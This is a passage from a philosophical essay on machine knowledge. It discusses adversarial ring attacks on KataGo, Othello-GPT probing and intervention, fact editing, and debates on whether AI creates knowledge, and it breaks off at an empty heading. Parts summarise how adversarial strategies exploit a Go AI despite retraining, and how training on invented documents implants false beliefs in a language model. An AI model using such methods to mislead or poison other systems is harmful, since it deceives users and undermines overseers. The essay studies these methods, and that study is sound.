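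*Natural abstractions are real, but finding them is hard*, a related forum discussion, points out that the method would be exact if it kept a record of the points it had already counted, but this would take extra memory during the calculation. Wu thinks large rings are too rare in self-play for the network to gain much from learning a more complicated method. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, should cause no trouble, because they are common and a few layers can cover the whole shape.

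Wu inferred this from the program's behaviour, and some evidence inside the network supports it. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed only in one stone, which determined whether a ring was complete or broken. The activations were similar up to layer 25 and then differed sharply in a few places in layer 26. Training on ring positions changed the activations in the same places. These results fit Wu's explanation, because breaking a ring would stop the double counting, but they would also fit many others.

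The transformer's losses are evidence against blaming convolution, although a transformer could also learn to count in this way. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that only plays itself has an opponent with the same misjudgement, so it may never discover that rings are worth attacking. But the rarity of rings in training can't be the whole explanation. In the nine-round repair, 18 per cent of the defender's training games were against an attacker that used rings, and the defender still failed against new attackers.

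### Ignorance, narrow knowledge or a slip?

KataGo's code removes captured stones correctly, including rings, whenever the search reaches a capture, so it would be wrong to say that KataGo doesn't know the rule of capture. The code also marks stones with one, two or three liberties in the network's input. The network's mistake is to predict, many moves before the capture, that the ring will survive.

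*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) reports a more basic problem in a language model. A group is in atari when it has one liberty left. The test used 1,000 pairs of positions in which the same move gave atari in one position but not in the other. The model got both right in only 14.6 per cent of pairs and answered "atari" to both in 58.1 per cent. It seems to recognise the look of a group in trouble without reliably working out its liberties.

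KataGo might instead have the right information about rings and misapply it, as Leela's network does when later layers override a good move. To establish this, researchers would need to find an accurate estimate of a large ring's liberties in the middle layers and show that later layers discard it. The failed repairs suggest otherwise, because if an accurate estimate were already there, training the network to use it on some rings should have helped more with others.

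KataGo's network most likely has a method that works for familiar shapes. Some children similarly learn to subtract by taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column. They get 57 − 23 right because no column needs borrowing, but they think 53 − 27 is 34. Such a child knows something about subtraction, and a test without borrowing would not reveal what the child is missing.

Researchers can reliably trigger blind spots in human experts too. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave strong chess players a position with a familiar checkmate in five moves and a less familiar one in three. Many found the familiar mate but missed the shorter one, even though they said they were still looking. When the researchers changed the position so that the familiar mate no longer worked, similar players found the shorter one. The first group knew how to find the shorter mate, but the familiar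 idea got in the way.

People differ from KataGo mainly in how they fix such a gap. Tseng and colleagues note that it is easy to tell a novice how to defend against the ring attack. The novice can then count the liberties of any ring, because the explanation connects the new case to a rule they already know. KataGo's network needed many examples and still didn't learn the general method.

A 2023 comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, the forum post on which Wu also commented, described two possibilities. KataGo might have nearly the right concepts with one or two bugs, or it might have so many errors that every repair would be followed by a new exploit. Later results fall somewhere in between. Most of the attacks that Tseng's team found were variations on the ring, which suggests one bug that is hard to fix. But another attacker won 91 per cent of its games at 512 visits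 by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason.

### Knowing everything the best Go bot knows

The ring attack also bears on a challenge that predates its publication. In *Challenge* (May 2021), the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan asked readers to learn everything that the best Go program knows about Go, and named KataGo as the best one publicly available. Anyone who succeeded should be able to predict how the program would respond to a new counter-strategy without trying it, and to write a new program that plays the same way without copying the numbers in the original's network.

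By this standard, nobody understood KataGo in 2021. Professionals and amateurs had used it for practice and analysis since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the gap before them. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?* (2017) had argued that the knowledge in AlphaGo, an earlier program, was entirely implicit, and that people could extract it only by playing against the program. But years of ordinary play with KataGo didn't reveal this important gap in what it had learned.

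The commenter Donald Hobson doubted that full understanding was a clear goal. A Go program might have memorised a vast number of rules for particular situations, and the details might depend on the random numbers at the start of training. AlphaZero's preference for or against the Berlin defence seems to be one such detail. Someone could miss many of these details and still know everything true that the program had learned about Go.

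Another commenter asked about a program that first trains an AlphaZero-like network for a million years and then uses it to play. Filan replied that such a program knows what the trained network knows. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, disagreed. He argued that a trained network knows a lot about Go, roughly as a dog knows a lot about running, but that the procedure that trains it may know almost nothing. He compared the procedure to evolution, which produced animals that avoid death without itself knowing what death is.

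Filan objected that the procedure has to simulate games and decide who won, so one can easily extract the rules of Go from it. Filan is right on the causal-influence definition, because different rules in the code would produce a different network. But that is knowledge of the rules, which comes from the programmers. The procedure contains no information about good strategy until it has run, and Filan later suggested asking what the program knows at different times. Similarly, longer or better training might produce a network that judges rings correctly, but this wouldn't mean that the 2022 network knew how to.

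### Does a sorting algorithm know how to sort?

Ngo answered Filan's objection with an example from the thread under *Challenge*: quicksort, a standard method for putting a list in order. Ngo would say that quicksort sorts lists, not that it knows how to, because "knows" adds only misleading human associations. For Ngo, knowing something requires a model that matches reality fairly well and from which one can extract the thing fairly easily. The model must also have some "flexibility and generality", since otherwise even rocks would know the laws of physics.

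Generality, in the sense of range across situations, can't distinguish knowing from merely doing, because quicksort has more of it than KataGo. Quicksort correctly sorts every list, including lists nobody has written down, while KataGo fails on a whole class of positions.

Ngo's remarks suggest another kind of range, because he says that a simple simulator can't do "additional processing" with the rules it contains. Someone who understands alphabetical order can sort a list, find a name in it, notice one that is out of place or guess where a missing page belongs. Quicksort only sorts. KataGo's network has more range than quicksort, because it uses the same internal calculation to estimate the chance of winning, suggest a move, and predict the opponent's next move and who will own each point.

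This second kind of range is a more plausible requirement for knowledge, though it comes in degrees, and it allows for narrow knowledge. A child who has learned only that seven sevens are 49 knows very little arithmetic, but can use that fact to answer a question, check a bill or correct a friend. Range across situations still matters for deciding what a system knows. The ring attack is evidence that KataGo's network knows how to judge familiar groups, but not groups in general.

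### What the definitions imply

The causal-influence definition doesn't distinguish KataGo's good judgements from its bad ones. If the network counts liberties twice, the inflated total affects its moves just as an accurate total would, so both are knowledge if false information counts as information. The persistence definition may include the faulty method too, because networks that used it won games in self-play and training kept it. Deutsch could reply that knowledge has to survive criticism, and that self-play is weak criticism when the opponent shares the mistake. That reply seems right, but then we can't tell from the method's success in training alone whether it is knowledge.

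On Ryle's view, which looks for know-how in performance, KataGo knows how to play Go but not how to defend a large ring.

If we infer beliefs from behaviour, KataGo believes that the ring is safe. On the traditional definition, this belief can't be knowledge because it is false. KataGo's correct beliefs about ordinary groups are harder to classify. On Goldman's later view, they are knowledge if a reliable process produced them, but how reliable a process is depends on how we describe it. "Judging groups of stones" is extremely reliable, while "judging groups by a method that fails for large rings" sounds less reliable. Epistemologists call this the generality problem.

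As with Henry and the fake barns, the answer may also depend on the surroundings, which for KataGo means the opponent. Large rings hardly ever occur in KataGo's games against professionals, but they are always a possibility against Pelrine. So the same network, evaluating the same ordinary group, might know that the group is safe when playing a professional but not when playing Pelrine.

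## Language models: board positions and facts learned from text

Unlike KataGo's network, which receives the Go board as its input, a language model receives only text, divided into tokens (words or parts of words). In its basic training, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of writing, so anything it learns at this stage about France or arthritis has to come from what people wrote. It is hard to compare a network's contents with the whole world, so researchers began by comparing them with a board game.

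### A board the network never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if the new disc traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can trap discs in several directions, so a list of moves doesn't directly show whose disc is on each square.

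In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, which the network received as a sequence of arbitrary symbols. The researchers did not give it the rules or any information that the symbols stood for places on a grid. On new games, its top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To test for memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any of the games that start with one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on games outside its training data was still only 0.02 per cent.

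They then trained probes to predict, from the network's activations, whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes misclassified about 1.7 per cent of squares. Probes of the same kind misclassified about 26 per cent on a copy of the network with random weights. As with Leela's network, this control shows that the lower error rate comes from what the network learned in training and not from the probe.

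These probes were small neural networks. Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums, got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why: the network doesn't record discs as black or white but as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to that player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when

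$$m\,t = 1$$

and white when the product is −1. A weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ can't reproduce their product. When researchers asked linear probes for "mine" or "yours" instead, accuracy rose above 99 per cent. The board had been there in a simple form all along, but the first linear probes were looking for the wrong categories.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) retells a thought experiment that shows what evidence was still missing. A crow listens to people playing Othello and learns to call out legal moves. Somebody then finds a grid of two kinds of seed near its perch that matches the current board position. The seeds might have nothing to do with the calls, which one could test by swapping a seed and listening to what the crow calls next.

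Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activations in small steps until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed, for instance a black disc on E6 instead of a white one. They repeated this at each later layer, because those layers also draw on unaltered information about the game. Then they compared the network's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 2.68 mistakes per position without the edit and 0.12 with it, counting illegal moves included and legal moves left out. They also tested positions that no legal game can reach, so the network can't have learned what to do in them by seeing them in training. There the edit reduced the average from 2.59 mistakes to 0.06.

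So Othello-GPT's internal state tracks the board, and the model uses that state to choose moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the tracking test on seven language models and found that all of them learned the board's layout.

### One board or many local rules?

Two different openings in Othello can lead to the same position, after which the same moves are legal. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks accept the same moves after both openings. They sampled 30 continuations that a network accepted after one opening, and the network failed if it rejected any of them after the other. Othello-GPT passed in 98 per cent of cases, while a second version, which Li's team had trained on human championship games, passed in none.

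The zero probably exaggerates the difference. The test treats a move as accepted if its probability is above 1 per cent. A network that imitates experts may give a bad but legal move a probability of 2 per cent after one opening and 0.5 per cent after another, and it then fails even if it tracks the board correctly. In a second test, which doesn't have this problem, the researchers replaced some of each network's moves with random legal ones and let it continue. When they replaced 10 per cent of the moves, Othello-GPT still completed 97 per cent of its games legally, while the championship version completed 5 per cent.

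*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a model learns the structure of its world only as far as its training data require. Shortcuts fail in the odd positions that random games reach but experts' games rarely do. This explanation is plausible, but the model trained on championship games also had far fewer games to learn from, roughly 112,000 against 20 million, so its failure may be partly due to lack of data.

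Vafa and colleagues found a similar failure in networks they trained on directions for Manhattan taxi rides. One network almost always proposed a legal turn, and a probe identified the current intersection 91 per cent of the time. Yet the network passed only 10 per cent of the tests in which two routes led to the same place. When the researchers forced a random legal detour on 1 per cent of its turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent. A map reconstructed from another network's routes contained streets that would have to pass over other streets. A probe can therefore succeed on a network that lacks a coherent map.

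Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, studied how Othello-GPT computes its moves by trying to predict the activity of single units from short rules about the board. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 units they examined in one layer. A typical rule is that a certain square is legal because of one diagonal. For squares away from the centre, switching off the units for one pattern reduced the probability of a move that was legal because of that pattern to below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of cases. When the move was legal because of a different pattern, this happened in only 0.76 per cent of cases.

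Having many local rules doesn't by itself count against Othello-GPT. Whether a move is legal depends on patterns along lines, so a unit for each pattern is a reasonable way to find legal moves once the board is known. The rules for updating the board are more worrying. One, which Singh and colleagues cite from earlier work, is that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to that player. This is usually a good guess, but the move to A4 may have been legal because of a column or a diagonal, in which case the row would not have changed. The network presumably combines many such guesses and usually gets the right answer. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) reasonably concludes that in such a case the internal board explains only part of the behaviour.

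The least favourable evidence comes from teaching networks new tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained several types of network to predict Othello moves, then retrained them on small sets of examples in which each board had an arbitrary label, 0 or 1. A network that represents boards should give the same label to two games that reach the same board. A transformer did this 70 per cent of the time, but so did one with no Othello training. The trained transformer was also worse at giving different labels to different boards. When another type of network was retrained to reproduce the whole board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged, having recovered "enough of" the board to predict moves.

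This is compatible with the success of the probes. An error rate of 1.7 per cent per square sounds tiny, but if errors were independent, a probe would get all 64 squares right only

$$0.983^{64} \approx 0.33$$

or a third of the time. It is less clear how far the 2025 results apply to Othello-GPT itself. In one place the paper puts its networks' share of legal top moves at about 90 per cent, and in another at nearly 100 per cent, while Othello-GPT's share was 99.99 per cent. Retraining can also damage or bypass information that a network used before.

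The same study included a network that predicted the orbits of planets almost perfectly. The researchers retrained it to predict the force of gravity on each planet and looked for a formula that fitted its answers, but they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. The network evidently hadn't learned Newton's law, but Kepler could also predict orbits without knowing it. We can say that Kepler knew how planets move without knowing why, and the network may know something about how they move.

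### Understanding in fragments

Othello-GPT is one of four examples in an April 2026 paper by the philosopher David Freeborn. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes that a system understands a property of something else, its target, if:

- part of the system works as an adequate model of the target;
- that model tracks the property without memorising it;
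- there are "bridge principles" that connect the terms of the model with the target;
- the system can use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

The second condition excludes a table that simply lists all the training examples. Freeborn makes the idea precise with description lengths. A hypothesis $H$ captures a pattern in data $D$ only if

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D)$$

where $L$ is the number of bits needed to write something down. A rough calculation suggests that Othello-GPT meets this requirement. Its training data contained about 1.2 billion moves. Writing one down takes 5.9 bits if any of 60 squares is possible, but only 3.3 bits if we know the board and about ten moves are legal. That saves some three billion bits in total, while the network's 25 million weights take up 800 million bits at 32 bits each.

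Freeborn concludes that Othello-GPT understands the game and the state of the board, because probes show that it has a model of them and interventions show that it uses that model. But Freeborn also argues that deep learning usually produces "fractured" understanding, which is real but made of pieces that work locally and give each other little support. The rule about A4 is a good example, because confirming it would not show whether the network handles the opposite corner correctly. Newton's laws are different, because evidence about cannonballs also supports what the laws imply about planets.

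This account makes sense of the conflicting experiments by allowing understanding to come in degrees, but it doesn't settle how many separate pieces a system can have before it no longer has a model. Even given the bridge principles, one can accept that the network contains the right structure and still doubt that the structure is about Othello. People decided that one of the network's symbols stands for the square D6, and the network would be exactly the same if the symbols came from another activity with the same structure.

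Freeborn distinguishes whether language models in general understand language from whether they thereby understand the world, and leaves both questions for later work. How these models handle individual facts is some evidence about the second question.

### Answers that a model doesn't give

Asking a model a question once is a poor way to find out what its weights contain. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Zorik Gekhman and colleagues gave three openly available models factual questions and collected 1,000 answers from each model to each question. For every question they formed all the pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Their measure of knowledge is the share of pairs in which a score ranks the correct answer higher:

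$$K = \frac{\text{pairs with the correct answer ranked higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

For example, two correct answers and three incorrect ones form six pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. If the correct answer has the higher score in five of them, $K$ is about 0.83.

The researchers compared external and internal scores. External scores use only the model's outputs, such as the probability it gives to an answer or to the judgement that the answer is true. The internal score comes from a linear probe of the model's activations, trained to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. On average, $K$ was 40 per cent higher with the internal score. In some cases the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, even though the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

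Like Leela's value head, the probe only has to recognise a good answer, which is easier than producing one. The probe also learned from labelled examples, so it may have picked up general signs of a correct answer, such as greater specificity. Still, a model that ranks the right answer first when it is included among the candidates contains some information about the fact.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), by Nitay Calderon and colleagues, uses behaviour alone to distinguish facts that a model has not stored from facts that it has stored but fails to recall. It draws on about four million responses from 13 models. The strongest, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, had stored between 95 and 98 per cent of the facts tested, so many of their errors were failures of recall. Such failures were more common for obscure facts and for questions asked in reverse, and letting a model reason before it answered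 corrected many of them.

Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the problem with reversed questions in 2023. When they asked GPT-4 to name a celebrity's parent, it was right 79 per cent of the time. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the celebrity child, it was right only 33 per cent of the time. Somebody who knows that Mary is Tom's mother can usually work out that Tom is Mary's son, although people also recall some things better in one direction, such as the alphabet. A model may have the information in one direction only, or have it in a form that it can retrieve when asked one of the questions but not the other.

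### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Editing a stored fact changes a model's weights rather than its activations. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for where a model retrieves a fact, such as one about the Eiffel Tower. They added noise to the words "Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer answered correctly, then restored the original activations one at a time to see which ones brought back the correct answer. The most effective ones were often in the middle layers, at the last token of the name.

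They treated one weight matrix $W$ in those layers as a store that turns a key $k$, standing for the subject, into a value $v$, standing for what the model retrieves about it. To make the store return a new value $v_*$ for the key $k_*$, they changed the matrix to

$$W' = W + (v_* - Wk_*)\,u^\top \quad\text{with}\quad u^\top k_* = 1$$

Multiplying this out gives $W'k_* = Wk_* + v_* - Wk_* = v_*$, as required. The researchers chose $u$ so that the edit would disturb other keys as little as possible. After one such edit, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even in sentences with quite different wording.

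This shows that the model's statements about the tower depend on its weights in a fairly specific way. It doesn't show that the edited layer stored the fact, since changing one layer can change the answer even if the fact is stored elsewhere. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the layers that restored an answer best were not reliably the best layers to edit.

The edits also leave many related facts unchanged. Meng and colleagues point out that the edits work in one direction, so a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may not mention the tower when asked about Rome's landmarks. In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues tested thousands of edits for "ripple effects", meaning changes to other facts that should follow from the edit. If the tower is in Rome, for instance, it is no longer in France. The editing methods often failed to make such changes, and stating the new fact in the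 prompt worked better.

Even the direct effect is weaker than it first seemed. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Wanli Yang and colleagues report that editing methods succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time under realistic conditions, compared with 96.8 per cent in earlier tests. Many of those tests gave the model the beginning of the right answer and checked whether it could continue.

In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Stewart Slocum and colleagues studied how deeply a model believes a false fact implanted in it. They tested whether the model applied the fact to problems several steps removed from it, whether it maintained the fact when challenged, and whether probes could distinguish the implanted fact from genuine ones. Implanting the fact by editing particular weights worked badly, but training the model on many invented documents that treated the fact as true often did well on all three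 tests, unless the fact contradicted something very basic.

A person who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would change many other beliefs, or at least be puzzled. A successful direct edit is therefore evidence against saying that the model believes the new fact in the way people do. But the results with invented documents suggest that the editing method is responsible, since a falsehood learned from enough text can become as well connected to other facts as a truth.

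### Do these models know anything?

Yildirim and Paul contrast "instrumental knowledge", which allows useful predictions without grounded understanding, with the "worldly knowledge" that people have. They ask how much worldly knowledge there is in instrumental knowledge, which is a useful question because the answer can differ from case to case. Othello-GPT gained a usable representation of the board from learning to predict moves, while the orbit network predicted positions without learning Newton's law.

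Goddu and colleagues answered that language models don't know anything. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, they think the models have no genuine beliefs and no grounded grasp of meaning or truth. Evidence of tracking and use can't refute this, since a system could do both without grasping meaning or truth. But it does count against the separate claim that the models contain only associations between words.

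Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, come close to making that claim. They describe generating text as a random walk from word to word, and argue that nothing inside the model distinguishes true continuations from false ones, because it samples both from the same distribution. Othello-GPT's output is also a random walk, but the network computes the probability of each step from a board. Gekhman's probe also found a difference between right and wrong answers in the activations. Quattrociocchi and colleagues have a stronger case when they say that training to predict text doesn't reward truth as such.

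Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and others have argued from computational complexity theory that nobody can feasibly recreate open-ended human thinking by scaling up machine learning. Van Rooij and Guest therefore call current systems "decoys", which tempt psychologists to mistake success at particular tasks for human-like thinking. For example, someone who saw only the taxi network's routes would guess that it had a map of Manhattan. But this warning is about whether a system resembles a human mind. If genes can have knowledge, as Deutsch maintains, a model might have it without that resemblance.

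Others set aside the question of minds and judge what the models produce. *The Polite Liar* treats an output such as "Your package arrives Tuesday" as a claim to knowledge, and criticises it if the model had no access to the delivery records. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, follow Goldman's idea of reliability: a system that reliably tracks truth can produce justified outputs without understanding truth. This approach suits people who have to decide whether to rely on an answer. It also makes it urgent to ask whether a model's outputs reflect the facts in its training text or the popular mistakes.

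### A fact and a popular falsehood

Canberra is the capital of Australia. The Great Wall of China is not visible to the naked eye from the Moon, but many people have written that it is. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 95 per cent of the relevant sentences in a model's training text name Canberra as the capital, while 5 per cent name Sydney, and that 70 per cent of those about the Wall say it is visible. If $f$ is the share of sentences that make a claim and $p$ is the probability the model gives to it, then training tries to minimise the average of

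$$-f\ln p - (1-f)\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $p = f$. The model will therefore give Canberra a probability of 95 per cent and the visible Wall 70 per cent. The same procedure adjusts the same kind of weights in both cases, and nothing in the formula refers to Australia or the Moon.

Real models take account of context, so a model can learn to say in a children's quiz that the Wall is visible and in an article about myths that it isn't. Developers also train models further to give accurate answers. But models still pick up common mistakes from text. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tested the models of the time on 817 questions, many of which invite a popular misconception. The best model answered truthfully 58 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, because they were better at imitating what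 people write, including the mistakes.

If researchers altered the weights behind either claim, the model's answers would change. So the causal-influence definition counts both claims as knowledge, if false information counts as information. The persistence definition may count both too, since each claim has long led people to repeat it. To exclude the claim about the Wall, we have to add another condition.

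We could add truth as a condition, which excludes the claim about the Wall and keeps the one about Canberra. Or we could add tracking, which requires that the model's answer would change if the fact were different. If Australia had chosen a different capital, newspapers, atlases and government documents would name that city, and so would the model. But people were writing that the Wall was visible from the Moon decades before anyone had been there to look, so they would have written it whether or not it was true.

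These two additions give the same result here but not always. Suppose a bakery has advertised for thirty years that it sells the most pies in town, without ever checking, and this year the claim happens to be true. A model that learned the claim from the advertisements has and uses true information, but that information tracks what the bakery says rather than its actual sales. The model is right by luck, as Smith was about the ten coins. Its information would count as knowledge if the added requirement were only truth, but not if it were tracking.

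### Learning about the world from what people write

One could object that a language model tracks only text, not the world. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a brilliant octopus that listens in on messages between two stranded people and learns to predict them so well that it can impersonate one of the two. The imitation fails when a sensible reply depends on things around the people that the octopus has never observed.

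We often track one thing by tracking another. A doctor tracks a patient's temperature by reading the height of the mercury in a thermometer. Similarly, a language model can track the world by tracking text, if the text depends on the world. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that they could use simple probes to read the rough latitude and longitude of places from the activations of the language model Llama 2. How people write about a place depends on where it is, and that was enough for the model to recover part of a map.

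The quality of this indirect tracking depends on the writers. Othello-GPT had ideal conditions, because a program that always obeyed the rules generated all 20 million of its games. Human writing, by contrast, contains lies, jokes and errors that people copied from one another. Training also ends, so if a country changes its prime minister the next day, the model will keep giving the old name until somebody retrains it or gives it newer text.

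People learn most of what they know from testimony, which is what others say and write. Few of us have measured the distance to the Sun or seen our birth certificate being filled in. Someone blind from birth can know that the sky is blue. So if learning something only from other people's words ruled out knowing it, we would know much less about the world than we think we do. Marchal and colleagues make the same point about everyone's dependence on experts.

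However, a blind person connects what people say about the sky with the many things they have touched and heard, while a model that learns only from text has no such experience. People can also check a claim, or ask where the speaker got it. Philosophers have long disagreed about how much of this checking a hearer must do. David Hume thought that we need evidence that witnesses are generally reliable, while Thomas Reid thought that we are entitled to believe them unless there is a reason for doubt.

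A model that absorbs most of what it reads is much like a trusting child on Reid's view. Hume's view would require it to favour reliable sources. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues found some sign of this in a 2023 experiment. They marked useful documents with one random string of characters and useless ones with another. After training on these, a language model learned more from new documents that carried the first mark. This shows that a model need not learn equally from all text, though that is a long way from weighing evidence.

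Testimony also raises the question of whether speakers must know what they say for others to learn it from them, which matters when a language model is giving the answers. Jennifer Lackey describes a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches the theory accurately because it is her job. Her pupils seem to learn about evolution from her, even though she doesn't believe it. If they do, a person could learn from a language model that Canberra is the capital of Australia, whether or not the model believes anything.

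The pupils can rely on the teacher because she is accurate about the whole subject. A model may be accurate about capitals and wrong about pies, and its tone may not show the difference. *The Polite Liar* gives the example of a model that is 70 per cent confident in each of 50 answers and gets exactly 35 right. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but if it states every answer flatly, the user cannot tell which 15 are wrong.

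## New proofs by AI: having knowledge and creating it

A language model that learns from text that Canberra is the capital of Australia may have knowledge, but it hasn't created any, because people already knew this. It is harder to say that AlphaZero, or the programs that proved famous conjectures in 2026, created no knowledge, because nobody had their results beforehand. Some followers of Popper and Deutsch still hold that no existing program has created knowledge, though a program may contain a great deal of it.

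### More knowledge than Stockfish, but none of it new

A defender of the causal-influence definition took this position in an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum. The defender agreed with a sceptical reader that AlphaZero has more knowledge than Stockfish, but added that "it's not new knowledge to the world". The defender argued that people invented chess and gave AlphaZero the rules, that AlphaZero "uncovered new efficiencies" within those rules, and that it takes a human to turn these efficiencies into new knowledge.

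The reader replied that people study AlphaZero's games because the play is so novel. It seemed to violate the basics of chess and surprised even the programmers. If knowledge is information that has influence, AlphaZero's play meets the definition because it changes how people play.

Even grandmasters solved only a quarter of the puzzles based on AlphaZero's ideas before they had studied its lines.

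The word "uncovered" suggests another argument, that good chess moves were in the rules all along and AlphaZero only discovered them. Hall, in *Knowledge Creation*, a defence of Deutsch's view, distinguishes discovering from creating. A potter discovers clay, which was already in the riverbank, and creates a pot. But if AlphaZero only discovered its moves because they were already in the rules, then Euclid created nothing either, since theorems follow from axioms in much the same way. Hall avoids this result by saying that people create explanations and use them to discover facts. Similarly, it was always a fact about chess that a certain queen sacrifice wins, but the weights that led AlphaZero to the sacrifice did not exist before training.

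But novelty alone is too low a standard. In Sana's 2025 podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch calls adding 357 to 753 in one's head mindless because it only applies existing knowledge. The answer may still be new to the person who works it out. Popper's unread books of logarithms contained many figures that nobody had calculated, but the creative work was devising the method. So the defender needs a reason to think that AlphaZero's training is more like addition than research. There are four possible reasons: people chose the problem, people fixed the rules, people designed the learning algorithm, and the program can't explain what it found.

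### Trying the reasons on evolution and a dog

Deutsch holds that evolution creates knowledge, so he can't consistently accept a reason for denying that AI creates knowledge if it would also rule out evolution. A dog that learns to open a box is a useful second test, because at least one of his followers denies that the dog creates knowledge.

The forum defender points out that people invented games because they were bored, and that a program which never gets bored would have no such problem to solve. Genes, by contrast, face problems in nature and die out if they fail to solve them, so evolution passes this test. The dog half passes, since the hunger is its own but somebody else shut the food in the box. But the test gives the wrong answer for people. In 1939 a student named George Dantzig arrived late for a statistics lecture at Berkeley, copied two well-known unsolved problems from the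 blackboard, thinking they were homework, and later handed in solutions. He created the solutions even though someone else had chosen the problems.

As for fixed rules, the defender imagines chess on an infinite board where unfamiliar pieces keep turning up, and says AlphaZero couldn't cope with it. That is surely true, and it limits how far AlphaZero's knowledge extends, but it doesn't show that the program created nothing on the ordinary board. Evolution also works under fixed laws of physics, although organisms keep changing one another's surroundings, and the dog's latch works the same way every time.

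The designed algorithm is a more serious reason because it means the knowledge has a different author. In another online discussion, a follower of Deutsch said that evolution had put flexible algorithms in the dog's genes, and that learning to open a box only adjusts their settings. A critic brought up orcas that hunt seal pups by stranding themselves on the beach. Only two pods are known to do this, and there is evidence that adults teach it to their young. Another participant still guessed at first that something in the orcas' genes caused it. Someone else complained that no animal could ever be a counterexample to this view.

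The complaint seems fair. Suppose one puppy learns to open a box by pulling a rope, and its brother learns to open another by pressing a pedal. If we swap the boxes, each will start by doing the wrong thing. Their genes don't explain the difference, because their ancestors never encountered either box. Edward Thorndike ran similar experiments in the 1890s, mostly with cats, and found that the time they took to escape usually fell gradually. He concluded that they had not reasoned out how the latch worked, but they had certainly acquired information and used it.

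Similarly, the people who wrote AlphaZero's training procedure could have studied the code for years without learning when to advance the pawn at the edge of the board. Children also inherit their ability to learn, and nobody credits evolution with what they learn at school. The follower answers that a child's knowledge can keep growing in ways a dog's can't, because people are what Deutsch calls "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. This answer makes the third reason depend on the fourth.

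The fourth reason can't be a general requirement, since evolution explains nothing. A bat's genome, for example, contains no account of why echoes reveal moths. Yet Deutsch wrote in *The Beginning of Infinity*, in a passage that Hall quotes, that creative thought achieves "unpredictable creation ex nihilo [from nothing]. So does biological evolution. No other process does." If evolution can create knowledge without explaining anything, a program might too. A lack of explanations would show only that the program hasn't created *explanatory* knowledge, which is plausible for AlphaZero and the dog.

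### Are there only two sources?

Bruce Nielson calls the last sentence of that passage the "two sources hypothesis". The immune system is the most instructive of his counterexamples in *Counter Examples To Deutsch's Theory of Knowledge?*. When an unfamiliar virus infects someone, a few B cells happen to make antibodies that fit it slightly. As those cells multiply, their antibody genes mutate rapidly, and the cells whose antibodies fit best multiply most. Within weeks the antibodies fit much better, and some of the cells with the improved genes can survive for decades. This can happen even if none of the patient's ancestors ever met the virus, so the improved genes can't have come from the evolution of the species.

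If "evolution" means only the history of species, the immune system is a third source of knowledge. One can reply that the immune system is evolution too, on a small scale and inside one body, but then "evolution" includes any process of variation and selection, and a computer can run one. In 2006 NASA launched small satellites with an antenna whose odd, bent shape came from simulated mutation and selection. Deutsch has doubted that such artificial evolution creates knowledge, because the programmer may have supplied most of it by choosing the building blocks. That possibility is worth checking in each case, but it doesn't show that artificial evolution never creates knowledge.

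Nielson also asks whether human knowledge is a physically different kind of thing or just the product of a broader and deeper search. Hall thinks it must be special in some way. If new explanations were only rearrangements of old ideas, he argues, then the iPhone would be a rearrangement of the ideas behind cave drawings, and ultimately of the hot soup after the Big Bang. But a new gene is a rearrangement of the same four letters, and Hall agrees that evolution is creative. He also says that nobody yet knows how minds create knowledge, only that they do. It is therefore hard to be sure that a given program doesn't create knowledge, unless one can point to something missing from its output.

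### Proving the Riemann hypothesis

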